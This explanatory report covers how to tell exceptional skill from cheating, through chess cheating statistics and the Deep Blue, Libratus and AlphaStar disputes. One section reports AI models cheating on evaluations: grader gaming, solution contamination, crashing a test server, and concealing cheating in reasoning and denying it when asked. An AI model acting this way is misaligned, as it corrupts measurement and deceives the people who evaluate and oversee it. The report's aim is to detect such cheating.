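# Telling genuine superhuman skill apart from illicit information access in AI systems

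## Why exceptional results can look like cheating

A performer who does far better than expected may be exceptionally skilled, or may have used information that the rules of the game or test withhold, such as a chess engine's move, an opponent's hidden cards, or a leaked answer key. This report calls the use of such information illicit information access, whether or not the performer intended to cheat. If an AI model comes across the answers in an unlocked folder and uses them, it has had illicit access, and its score no longer measures what the examiner wanted to measure.

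Exceptional results can look like cheating in people as well as in AI systems. In 1982, eighteen students of Jaime Escalante, a mathematics teacher at Garfield High School in East Los Angeles, passed the Advanced Placement calculus exam. The Educational Testing Service became suspicious because students had made the same error on the sixth problem and used the same unusual variable names. It asked fourteen of them to retake the exam. Twelve agreed, and all did well enough to have their scores reinstated. The retest showed that these twelve knew calculus, but it did not show how the shared error got onto the first papers. Some students may have copied an answer even though they could have passed honestly, or they may have picked up the same bad habit from their teacher.

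High marks alone cannot show whether a student mastered calculus or used a good crib sheet, since both produce high marks. Skill and cheating become harder to tell apart as the performer gets better. A perfect chess player and a mediocre one who relays perfect moves from a hidden engine will play the same game.

### Outcomes, decisions and routes

Evidence in such cases may concern the outcome, the individual decisions behind it, or the route by which information could have arrived. Outcomes (wins, scores, prize money) are the easiest to collect but the least useful for telling skill from cheating. They also depend on how other people perform. Regan (2025) notes in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* that when a chess player beats a string of much stronger opponents, the opponents often made more mistakes than usual. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international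 chess master, built a statistical test that chess officials use when somebody alleges cheating.

Decisions provide more detail, such as which moves a player chose, which steps a solver took, and which errors appear. Shared errors are usually stronger evidence of cheating than shared correct answers, because two people can reach the same correct answer independently. In chess, the natural comparison is with an engine, a program that calculates moves. In *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), Regan told the Los Angeles Times that ordinary code on a phone could now beat any human, including Magnus Carlsen. A player whose moves match an engine's too closely may therefore come under suspicion. But strong players also find strong moves, and some positions have only one sensible move.

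Evidence about how information reached a player or system usually concerns devices, files, network access and, for AI models, training data. In bridge, it can also concern the way a card is laid on the table. Bridge partners may signal to each other only through the values of the cards they play, never through gestures or the way they lay a card down. Accusers alleged that the professionals Fantoni and Nunes laid their opening card vertically when they held an ace, king or queen in that suit, and horizontally when they did not. Boonstra and Meester (2024), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, analysed 85 such cards, of which 83 fitted the alleged code. This is evidence about a side channel, an unintended route for information. The calculation leaves out the pair's winnings, because the match between cards and code would be just as strange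 if they had lost every board.

Access to outside help doesn't prove that a player used it. A phone found switched off in a bag under the player's chair might have supplied moves, or the player might never have taken it out. Investigators who find no device can't rule out access either, because their search may have been poor.

### From a rare result to the odds of cheating

Analysts in chess and many other fields usually express how surprising a result is as a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which the result differs from what they expect of an honest performer.

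$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A fair coin flipped 100 times gives 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 heads is a z-score of 4. If honest results follow the bell curve, each z-score corresponds to a frequency. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) gives the frequencies below; the last column is calculated by division.

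| z-score | Honest performers who reach it or higher | Expected number among 100,000 honest players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | about 2,275 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | about 135 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | about 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,486,914 | about 0.03 |

The middle column gives the probability of the result if the player is honest, but an investigator wants the probability that the player is honest given the result. Boonstra and Meester say that treating the first as the second answers the wrong question. This mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (2024) finds it behind an accusation over a winning streak, and calculates a 99.6 percent chance that the accused grandmaster was honest.

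Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other by combining the base rate with the Bayes factor. The base rate is how common cheating is among comparable performers before anyone looks at the case at hand. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the performer cheated than if the performer was honest.

$$\text{odds of cheating after the evidence} = \text{Bayes factor} \times \text{odds of cheating before it}$$

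In a hypothetical contest, one entrant in 10,000 cheats. An honest entrant has a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching some very high score, while cheats reach it half the time, since some of them cheat clumsily. The Bayes factor for cheating is therefore 0.5 divided by 0.0001, or 5,000. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 2 that a high scorer cheated, so the probability that a high scorer is honest is about two thirds. A headcount gives the same answer. Ten million entrants would include 1,000 cheats, of whom 500 reach the score, and 9,999,000 honest entrants, of whom about 1,000 reach it. If a test flagged every high scorer as a cheat, those 1,000 honest entrants would be false positives.

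If instead one entrant in 50 cheats and nothing else changes, the same score gives odds of about 100 to 1 that the entrant cheated.

Regan estimates that between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 chess players cheat in person, and between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100 cheat online. His shortcut is to multiply the odds from the z-score by the base rate. A z-score of 4 corresponds to odds of about 30,000 to 1, which fall to 3 to 1 in person, using the rate of 1 in 10,000, and 300 to 1 online, using the rate of 1 in 100. The Court of Arbitration for Sport requires "comfortable satisfaction", which Regan interprets as somewhere between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. A z-score of 4 might therefore be enough to convict an online player, but it should not be enough to convict someone playing in person.

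The shortcut assumes that every cheat scores that high. Regan's argument that this does no harm is doubtful. It relies on the claim that a test that misses nine cheats in ten will also miss nine in ten of the honest players who had a brilliant day. In *Doing Science Faithfully* (2026), however, Regan reports that the z-scores of presumably honest players conform to the bell curve. If they do, about one honest player in 31,574 reaches a z-score of 4 however many cheats the test misses, so a test that misses most cheats yields a smaller Bayes factor.

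A Bayes factor also needs a definite rival explanation. For the bridge pair, Boonstra and Meester compared the alleged code, assuming a slip one time in ten, with cards laid down at random, weighting every possible preference for horizontal placement equally. The evidence was more than 10<sup>19</sup> times more probable under the code. A factor that large outweighs almost any base rate of cheating, however low. But it does not rule out explanations other than the code and chance, and Boonstra and Meester say that their hypotheses do not cover every possibility.

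### Looking at many performers, or at one many times

Rare results turn up reliably once there are enough chances for them. Suppose 100,000 honest players each take a test once. The expected number with a z-score of 4 or more is 100,000 ÷ 31,574, or about 3.2. The chance that at least one of them gets there is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{31{,}574}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.96.$$

The figure of 100,000 is realistic, since according to Regan, prize-giving events under the international federation FIDE produce nearly that many player results every year. In 2023, Regan's screening, a rough first pass before the full test, found a player five standard deviations above expectation. The player had a modest rating in the 1400s and had scored four points out of nine, a result hardly anyone would bother to cheat for.

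Online the numbers are larger still. Players get through about a million games a day, so a million-to-one event should happen daily, as Regan points out in ChessBase's *Is Hans Niemann cheating?*

Over a single career, an honest player is likely to produce at least one result that looks suspicious. Regan (2013), in *Littlewood's Law*, considers a professional who plays a tournament every two months for 25 years, or 150 tournaments. The chance that at least one of them looks like a 1-in-100 performance is about 78 percent. It is therefore a mistake to search the whole career for that tournament and then claim odds of 99 to 1 against honesty, because an honest career would probably include one. Regan compares this to spilling a bag of marbles onto a carpet and noticing the shiniest, which is much less surprising than drawing a very shiny one blind from the bag.

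A high score is equally strong evidence against a particular player in a large field and a small one, provided the proportion of cheats is the same. Among 100,000 players with ten cheats, half of whom reach a z-score of 4, we would expect five guilty high scorers and about three innocent ones. Among a million players with a hundred cheats, we would expect fifty and thirty-two. The ratio is the same, and Bayes' rule with the right base rate already accounts for it. A large field does make the mere appearance of a high scorer uninformative. An accuser weakens the evidence by choosing which games, or which stretch of moves, to count after seeing them. Regan's screening guards against this by counting each game from turn 9 to turn 60 by default.

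Regan proposed a z-score threshold of 5 for cases where statistics are the only evidence. With roughly 1,000 performances a week in the main published game files of 2013, honest play would produce a score that high about once in 60 years. With the later count of 100,000 results a year, it would do so about once in 35 years.

Other evidence considerably lowers the z-score needed to infer cheating. Regan argues that so few honest players carry phones during play that one with a z-score of 4 would not come along in 60 years, and that even a score of 2.5 is serious if officials find a phone on the player. The extra fact must be relevant to cheating. A player with the same score and green sneakers would be even rarer, but the sneakers would add no evidence of cheating. Online platforms can also use records of clicks, move times and switches between windows. If two such measures are independent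 and equally weighted, their z-scores combine as (z₁ + z₂)/√2, so two scores of 3.5, neither decisive alone, give 4.95, a result with a chance probability of about 1 in 2.7 million.

### When "no human could do this" stops working

Much of this reasoning relies on there being a ceiling on how well people play. In chess, a rating of 2800 is world championship calibre, while the engine Stockfish 16 is rated 3544, according to Regan. The two rating lists are only roughly comparable, but taking the gap at face value, the standard formula predicts that the human would score between one and two points in a hundred games. It is therefore almost impossible for skill to explain a person playing at engine level for a whole season, and the Bayes factor in favour of outside help is very large.

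That argument fails when the player is a machine, because the probability of a superhuman result from honest skill is no longer close to zero, and often nobody knows what it is. Nobody treats Stockfish's rating of 3500 as a sign of cheating. A professional said that the poker program Libratus played as if it could see the cards, but that description would fit either a program that saw them or one strong enough not to need to. Calculating a z-score requires data on honest performers of similar strength. Regan has huge files of games by players of every rating, whereas a new AI model may have no peers, and its predecessors are a poor guide when each generation improves sharply on the last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the evaluation group METR, that the abilities models need for AI research are growing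 fast and becoming harder to measure.

Experts also become less able to judge the individual steps. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer reliably write hard enough questions, verify the reference answers, assess whole solutions or tell a difficult question from a badly posed one. The paper proposes having rival models challenge an answer while people judge only specific alleged errors, such as a counterexample to one step of a proof. This is a sensible way to test whether an answer is correct, but it doesn't show where the answer came from, since a correct solution copied from a leaked key would pass every challenge.

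The base rate of cheating also appears to be much higher for AI models than for tournament players. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute of its hacking tests, reports that every model attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Taken as a base rate, that gives odds of about 1 to 6 that a run involved attempted cheating, before considering its score.

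That figure does not apply to every surprising AI result, because attempts to cheat can fail and cheating covers more than illicit information access. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past test records at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation for two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, a model gets at information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. On two public benchmarks, successes through solution contamination made up at least 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the records. The highest figure, 4.8 percent, came from grader gaming on an internal hacking test, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. All these rates come from coding and hacking tasks, and the rate for a mathematics exam with no internet connection would presumably be different.

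Unlike a chess arbiter, AI evaluators can keep a transcript of the model's actions during the task, and sometimes of its written reasoning, and check it directly for illicit access to information. The actions are more useful than the reasoning, because AISI found that models often did not mention their cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit to it when asked. But the transcript starts only when the task does, so if the answer was in the training data, it may show no search or opened file.

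## Machines suspected of unfair help: Deep Blue, Libratus and AlphaStar

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5 in a six-game match in New York. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had supplied some of its moves.

### Moves that looked too good, and moves that looked too bad

Kasparov had beaten an earlier Deep Blue in 1996, and he won the first game of the rematch. In the second he set a trap that usually worked on computers, which tended to grab material whenever they could. According to The Independent's *Chess* column, the grandmasters watching expected Deep Blue, playing White, to move its queen to b6 on move 36 and start taking pawns, which would have let Kasparov's pieces become active. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pawn (36.axb5) and then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4), which prevented the counterplay. Kasparov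 resigned after White's 45th move. The next day his team told him that he could have forced a draw with an endless series of checks, which Deep Blue had also overlooked.

After the third game, Kasparov suggested in public that people might be making moves for Deep Blue. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) report that he based this on his knowledge of how computers played. He thought only the world's best players could find Be4, and he could not see how a program that found it could then miss an easy draw. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed the draw too.

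Such unevenness is much less strange in a machine than in a person, because a chess program finds nearly everything up to a certain depth and nothing beyond it. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the benefits of Be4 lay within Deep Blue's search depth, while the draw lay a few moves beyond it. This removes the supposed contradiction, though it doesn't rule out a helper who stepped in once and then left the machine alone.

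Deep Blue had also played an odd move at the end of game one. In a lost position, it was about to play a rook move that would have prolonged the game, but switched at the last second to another that lost at once. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that a bug had made it play a random move. In the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Hyatt at first dismissed this story, but withdrew the objection when somebody quoted the book by Deep Blue's designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. According to Hsu, the same bug had made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game, and a colleague fixed it on the night after game one.

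Campbell heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic of the move. He speculates that Kasparov came to overrate the machine and so did not look for the draw in game two. Kasparov denied, through his aide Mig Greengard, that the move had any effect on him.

The episode does show how hard it is to tell a bug from a deep idea by looking only at the move. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalls many moves that upset the team during development. They would assume a bug, investigate, and find that every other move lost or made the position much worse. The team misjudged these moves at first even though they could inspect Deep Blue, while Kasparov could see only the board.

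### What the logs settled

Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of the computer's calculations, especially for game two. According to the news report *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed the day before the last game to leave a copy with a neutral party, but after the match it refused to release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said nobody had helped the machine during play. IBM then turned down a rematch and dismantled Deep Blue. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM released the detailed logs only after that. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, puts the delay at roughly three years.

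Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who helped train Deep Blue, gives a different account of the delay. In reader comments signed with his name under Silver (2015), *Deep Blue's cheating move*, he writes that Kasparov saw the logs immediately after the match, and that IBM was slow to publish them out of indifference, not because it had something to hide. Kasparov wrote later that May that he still had not received the complete printouts. Both statements can be true if Kasparov saw only some of the logs.

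The log below, which Hyatt reproduces, is for the disputed 37th move. Its scores appear to be in hundredths of a pawn and its times in seconds.

| Search level | Move ranked first | Score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 (queen to b6) | 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 | 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Be4, after Qb6 fell to 32 | 37 | 182 |
| 12, cut off by the time limit | Be4 | 37 | 199 |

According to the log, one more level of search lowered the value of the queen move, and Be4 came out ahead by a twentieth of a pawn. This makes the choice look much less human than Kasparov suggested when he wrote in *Time* that Deep Blue showed "a very human sense of danger".

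Kasparov has never quite accepted this. He told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, 27 years after the match, that the queen move would have won two or three pawns and that IBM never showed him a variation bad enough to outweigh them. But in the log, Deep Blue never scored the queen move at more than about half a pawn.

Accounts of how long Deep Blue spent on Be4 still disagree with the log. Schaeffer and Plaat reported about 15 minutes and Kasparov remembers 14, but the last time in the log is a little over three minutes. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the recollections or in the reading of the log, but an investigator would want to check the log against the match clock.

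Relying on the logs also means trusting IBM. Another reader under Silver's article objects that IBM could have edited them before publication. Comparing the published logs with a copy lodged with a neutral party during the match would answer that objection. Forging a convincing search record is not trivial, since the easiest way to produce one is to have a machine that really finds the move, but IBM could have adjusted the program afterwards until it found the move. A stronger check would have been to run Deep Blue on the position in front of witnesses, but IBM gave up that option when it took the machine apart.

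IBM was Kasparov's opponent and also sponsored and hosted the match. Schaeffer and Plaat concede that Kasparov had a point about this, although they do not doubt the officials' integrity. Kasparov also complains that the machine crashed and restarted during games. The computer scientist Ken Thompson was there to monitor it, but Kasparov thinks even such an expert could not check what happened in a restart.

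### What later engines play

With Deep Blue no longer available, people tested the position on other machines. Hyatt ran the program Crafty on old hardware, and it rejected the queen move after about six seconds and chose Be4 within half a minute. In his memoir *Deep Thinking*, quoted on a chess forum in *Deep Blue* (dkl, 2021), Kasparov reports that the engine on his laptop slightly favoured Be4 in less than ten seconds. He writes that he had been wrong and owed the Deep Blue team an apology.

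In the same passage he says that within five years commercial engines could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, but this does not seem to hold for 36.axb5, the pawn exchange one move earlier. In 2006, nine years after the match, Mader gave the position to two leading programs. Fritz 9 ran for 21 hours and examined about 74 billion positions, and Deep Shredder 9 ran for 47 hours and examined about 65 billion. Mader estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion. Both programs still chose the queen move, and Mader found it hard to believe that Deep Blue had evaluated the position better than they did.

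In 2015, Silver found that Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8 all chose 36.axb5. They did not rate the queen move as a mistake either, as long as White followed it with Be4 and left the pawns alone. The engine comparison now counted against human help, though in 2006 it had counted mildly in favour. The argument that no computer would play a particular move therefore depends on which computers are used to test it.

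Agreement with later engines shows that a machine could find these moves, but not that Deep Blue did. It still greatly weakens Kasparov's original argument. If a machine working alone might well play Be4, and so might a grandmaster, the move has a Bayes factor close to one and barely changes the odds of cheating. The suspicion then rests on IBM's secrecy, but a company that had finished with chess and saw nothing to gain from a rematch would have behaved the same way as one with something to hide.

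### Libratus: "like it could see my cards"

Twenty years later, a poker program made a similar impression in a game of hidden information. In January 2017, Libratus, developed by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals, Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou. Halfway through, Kim said it felt like playing against a cheat, "like it could see my cards". Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker. Next Up* quotes him as immediately adding, "I'm not accusing it of cheating. It was just that good."

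The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017) report that Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being a forced bet that serves as poker's unit of account. With the big blind at $100, that comes to $14.70 a hand, or about $1.76 million in play money. (Press totals differ by $10,000. The $1,766,250 in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* fits the paper's rate, and the $1,776,250 in Nautilus is slightly too high for it.)

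Poker involves a lot of luck, so the organisers reduced its effect in two ways. They split the professionals into pairs and mirrored the deals, so that Libratus played one member of each pair with the same cards that the other member held against it. Neither side could then get better cards overall. When players had bet everything before the last card, the organisers divided the pot according to the average outcome over all possible remaining cards instead of dealing the rest. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for the result, equivalent to a z-score of about 3.5. The calculation assumes that the hands were independent, which was not quite true because both sides adapted during the match.

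All of this disposes of luck, but a program that could see the cards would have passed the same significance test, presumably by more.

Mirrored deals even make illicit access possible. A professional's hidden cards at one table were Libratus's own cards at the partner's table, so anyone who knew one side's cards at both tables would know every hidden card. The organisers therefore let only one member of each pair play in public and isolated the other in a private room. The same leak was possible in principle between the copies of Libratus at the two tables. The main assurance that it did not happen is the developers' description of how the program works.

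### How a program can seem to see the cards

Libratus aimed for an equilibrium strategy, which limits how much any opponent can win against it, whatever cards the opponent holds. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the idea with a small game. A coin lands heads or tails, and only the first player sees it. That player can either sell the coin, gaining 50 cents for heads or losing 50 cents for tails, or play on and let the second player guess how it landed. The first player loses a dollar if the guess is right and wins a dollar if it is wrong.

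Suppose the second player guesses heads a quarter of the time and tails the rest. If the coin is heads, playing on earns the first player on average

$$0.25 \times (-1) + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.50,$$

exactly what selling would earn. If it is tails, playing on earns

$$0.75 \times (-1) + 0.25 \times 1 = -0.50,$$

which again equals the result of selling. The first player knows the coin and cannot profit from the choice that the knowledge should inform. The second player has achieved this without any information at all, just by guessing in the right proportions.

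Bluffing works the same way. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, and the opponent has a middling hand that beats only a bluff. If one in three such bets is a bluff, calling wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 the rest of the time, which averages zero, the same as folding. The opponent will sometimes fold to a bluff and sometimes call a strong hand, and could easily feel that the bettor knows their cards, even though no cleverer choice would do better on average.

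Two features of Libratus probably strengthened the impression. From the third betting round onwards, it recalculated its strategy during play, taking account of every hand the opponent might hold. Each night it also worked on the three gaps in its strategy that the professionals had probed most, so a trick that worked one day might fail the next. According to Brown and Sandholm, these repairs used the opponents' bets, not their cards.

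There is also direct evidence that Libratus's strength came from calculation. Without the recalculation, it lost narrowly to the best earlier program, Baby Tartanian8, by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands (margin of error 1.5). With it, Libratus won by 6.3 (margin of error 2.8). If the strength had come from seeing the opponent's cards, switching off the calculation should not have mattered so much. However, the developers ran this test themselves, and against another program. They published an outline of the main algorithms but withheld the code because people play this form of poker for money.

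The professionals were much better placed than Kasparov to check for unfair help. Every evening both sides received the full record of the day's hands, including folded cards, and the professionals spent hours a day studying it with software and outside helpers. They could use it to test whether the program's bets depended on cards it could not see. They were looking for weaknesses rather than cheating, but four motivated experts had a fair chance of noticing if Libratus never bluffed into a strong hand.

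### AlphaStar: real skill through an unequal interface

The dispute over AlphaStar, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, concerned an advantage that DeepMind itself disclosed. AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which both sides act at once, building armies and fighting across a map much larger than the screen. A person sees one part of the map in detail at a time, has to move the camera to see another, and gives orders by mouse and keyboard. Enemy units stay hidden unless a player's units are close enough to see them.

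In games that DeepMind made public in January 2019, AlphaStar beat the professionals Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) by five games to nil each. It continuously received data on all its own units and all visible enemy units across the whole map, while a human player had to move the in-game camera to gather that information piece by piece. This was not illicit information access in the strict sense, because AlphaStar received no data on hidden enemy units.

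AlphaStar's second advantage was the speed and precision of its actions. DeepMind noted that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that the average was the wrong measure. Human totals include many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar's orders landed exactly where it aimed them, and in battles it briefly exceeded 1,000 actions a minute. Against MaNa, it directed groups of units on several sides of a fight at once and pulled back damaged units individually, which took both good tactics and control beyond what a human hand can manage.

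DeepMind also trained a version that had to decide where to point a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game. That single loss is weak evidence that the wide view had won the earlier games, as many viewers concluded. The new version had trained for only seven days, and DeepMind's internal ratings put camera versions nearly level with the original. MaNa's winning tactic also had little to do with what AlphaStar could see. He kept threatening its base with a small raiding party, and the program kept marching its army back to meet it.

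The better test came later in 2019, when DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera view and capped it at 22 actions in any five seconds, limits it had discussed with a professional player. AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's factions. DeepMind reported in *Nature* that it was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked players. Its interface still differed somewhat from a human player's, since it received lists of units instead of an image and could not misclick.

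Most of the skill was therefore real, but how much of the 10–0 score it explains is still unknown. A system that places above 99.8 percent of ranked players could still be weaker than the best professionals, and DeepMind had changed both the training and the interface from one version to the other. To measure the effect of the interface alone, DeepMind would have had to train two versions in the same way, one with each interface, and play both against the same professionals.

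## Finding engine help in chess moves: the Regan model and the Niemann affair

Kasparov suspected that a person was helping a machine. Chess officials now mostly worry about players getting help from machines, and often the moves are their only evidence.

A high rate of moves that match an engine's first choice can be a sign of engine help, but stronger players match more often, so no fixed limit works for everybody. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) gives match rates of 45.8 percent for players rated 2000 and 57.8 percent for players rated 2800, measured with an engine of that time. Match rates also depend on the positions. Regan's model therefore estimates how likely an honest player of a given rating is to choose each move in each position, and compares the player's total number of matches with the predicted total.

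### From move values to probabilities

An engine first gives every reasonable move a value in pawns. The loss δ (delta) is how much worse a move is than the engine's best one. Regan scales these losses because players pay less attention to a tenth of a pawn when one side is far ahead. The model contains no information about chess apart from the engine's values.

Two numbers describe the player. Sensitivity, s, concerns small differences between moves, and a lower s means that the player notices smaller ones. Consistency, c, concerns large mistakes, and a higher c means that the player makes fewer of them. *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess* (Regan, 2024) gives this formula for the probability of move i:

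$$p_i = p_1^{\,\exp\left((\delta_i/s)^c\right)}$$

Here p₁ is the probability of the best move. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, which determines p₁.

Suppose a position has three moves: the best one, one that loses 0.1 of a pawn, and one that loses 0.4. The formula gives these probabilities for three invented players:

| Player | Best move | Loses 0.1 | Loses 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
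| s = 0.10, c = 0.5 | 65% | 31% | 4% |
| s = 0.05, c = 0.5 | 73% | 27% | under 1% |
| s = 0.10, c = 1.0 | 67% | 33% | almost 0% |

Halving s makes the player better at telling the first two moves apart. Doubling c hardly affects that choice but almost eliminates the larger mistake. Regan associates the first kind of strength with Anatoly Karpov and the second with Mikhail Tal, both former world champions.

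To test a player rated 2400, Regan uses the values of s and c typical of that rating, so the prediction does not depend on the games under suspicion. These values come from in-person games played between 2010 and 2019. The current model also accounts for moves whose value changes as the engine looks further ahead. In about 15 percent of positions, it predicts that players will choose a particular inferior move more often than the best one.

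### From probabilities to a z-score

Adding up the probability of a match in every position gives the expected number of matches. If r is the probability of a match in a position, and m is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{\sum m - \sum r}{\sqrt{\sum r(1-r)}}$$

The sum under the square root is the variance, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose a strong master plays nine games. After the analyst removes the memorised opening moves and the positions where one side is winning easily, 250 positions remain.

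| Kind of position | Number | Chance of a match | Expected matches | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly forced | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.55 | 55.0 | 24.8 |
| Difficult | 100 | 0.35 | 35.0 | 22.8 |
| Total | 250 | | 137.5 | 49.9 |

The standard deviation is about 7.1. If the master matches the engine 165 times, 27.5 more than expected, the z-score is 3.9.

That score is slightly too high, because the formula treats the moves as independent, but a player who finds the right plan may find several good moves in a row. Regan corrects for this by lowering z-scores by 10 to 15 percent, a range he derived from millions of trials on resampled games. This reduces the master's score to between 3.3 and 3.5.

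The full test adds two measures. One also counts a move as a match if the engine rates it equal to its top move, and the other compares the player's average loss per move with the predicted loss. Regan combines all three measures into a single z-score.

### Why forced moves need discounting

If an opponent captures a queen and the player can recapture, almost anyone will find the engine's move. Suppose the same master had faced 100 nearly forced positions, 75 ordinary ones and 75 difficult ones. The expected number of matches would be 162.5, and the same 165 matches would give a z-score of only 0.4.

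Positions have a large effect on match rates in real games too. Karpov and Tal shared first place at Montreal in 1979, but Tal matched the engine on 61.6 percent of moves and Karpov on 49.9 percent, the lowest rate in the tournament. Karpov's positions explain most of this, since Regan's model predicted only 51.0 percent for him and 56.8 percent for Tal. At the Aeroflot tournament in 2012, grandmaster Le Quang Liem scored 3.5 out of 9 while matching the engine on 69.1 percent of moves, but the prediction for a player rated 2700 in those positions was already 61.7 percent.

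Regan's quick screening compares players with broad averages for their rating, without considering how difficult their positions were. The full test considers difficulty but takes hours of computing per game. According to *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025), the most common result of the full test is that the player's positions were more forcing than usual, which often brings a suspicious screening score back into the normal range.

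Regan can also use the same model to estimate a rating from a player's moves. He finds the values of s and c that make the predicted matches and losses equal the actual ones, then converts them to the chess rating scale. The result is the Intrinsic Performance Rating, or IPR, which measures the quality of the moves regardless of who won. It is imprecise over a single event. For Tal's 18 games in Montreal, Regan calculated an IPR of 2730, plus or minus 185, when Tal's official rating was 2615. An IPR also doesn't give the probability that an honest player would reach it, so it cannot replace the z-score.

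### How high the score must be

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set these thresholds:

| Evidence | z-score needed |
|---|---|
| Statistics alone, in-person play | 5.00 |
| Statistics alone, online play | 4.25 |
| Statistics in support of other evidence | 2.50 |

The online threshold is lower because cheating is more common online. FIDE has approved only Regan's method for calculating the scores. The rules have applied since November 2024, and FIDE (2026) lists no change to the thresholds in the decisions it published up to September 2026.

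The master in the example scores about 3.4, below both thresholds for a case based on statistics alone. To reach 5.00 after the correction, he would need 177 to 179 matches out of 250, or about 71 percent. But his score could support a case if an arbiter had also found a phone on him.

When a player exceeds the threshold at which statistics alone are enough for a case and FIDE brings one, the player has to rebut a presumption of cheating. The rules in FIDE (2022) already contained this presumption. The burden is heavy because an honest player who had the best tournament of their life may have no way to prove they didn't cheat. However, FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on the assumption that someone is playing too well for their rating.

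### Borislav Ivanov

In December 2012, the Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov, rated 2227, performed at grandmaster level over nine rounds in Zadar, Croatia. Organisers searched him and found nothing.

*The Crown Game Affair* (Regan, 2013) reports that Ivanov matched the engine on nearly 70 percent of moves. His IPR was between 3089 and 3258, depending on which games and moves Regan counted, while the highest official rating ever reached was Carlsen's 2861. Regan put the odds against such a result from honest play at about a million to one. After accounting for the base rate of cheating in in-person play, he put the odds that Ivanov cheated at 100 or 200 to one.

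A surprising result does not always come with engine-like moves. The Scottish master Alan Tate had a similar success in Croatia in 2010, but he matched the engine on only 51 percent of his moves, less often than the opponents he beat. Ivanov went ten moves in a row without a match in one game and seven in another, but those inferior moves did not hide the overall pattern.

There was also some evidence of how engine moves might have reached Ivanov. The organisers became suspicious and switched off the public broadcast of his moves for at least one game. Excluding the games without a broadcast made the deviation in the rest much larger. An accomplice following the broadcast and sending him moves would explain this, although a player who knows he is under suspicion may also play worse from nerves.

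Ivanov denied cheating. Later in 2013 he refused to take off his shoes for a search at a tournament in Bulgaria, and the Bulgarian federation banned him.

### The Niemann affair

In September 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament the next day. He gave no reason, but posted a clip in which the football manager José Mourinho says that if he speaks, he will be in big trouble. Many people took this as an accusation of cheating.

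Niemann then admitted to cheating online at ages 12 and 16 but denied ever cheating in person. Later that month, Carlsen said he believed Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Carlsen called Niemann's progress unusual and said Niemann had not seemed tense or fully focused in critical positions during their game.

Neither observation is strong evidence. People differ in how they behave under pressure, and Carlsen was already suspicious when he sat down to play. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) notes that the controversy over Niemann's rise from 2465 to 2700 exposed a lack of studies of how young players' ratings normally grow. Without such studies, it is hard to say how unusual his rise was.

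Regan told ChessBase that September that he had analysed Niemann's games from the previous two years and found no sign of cheating. The in-person games were within the normal range for a player of his strength.

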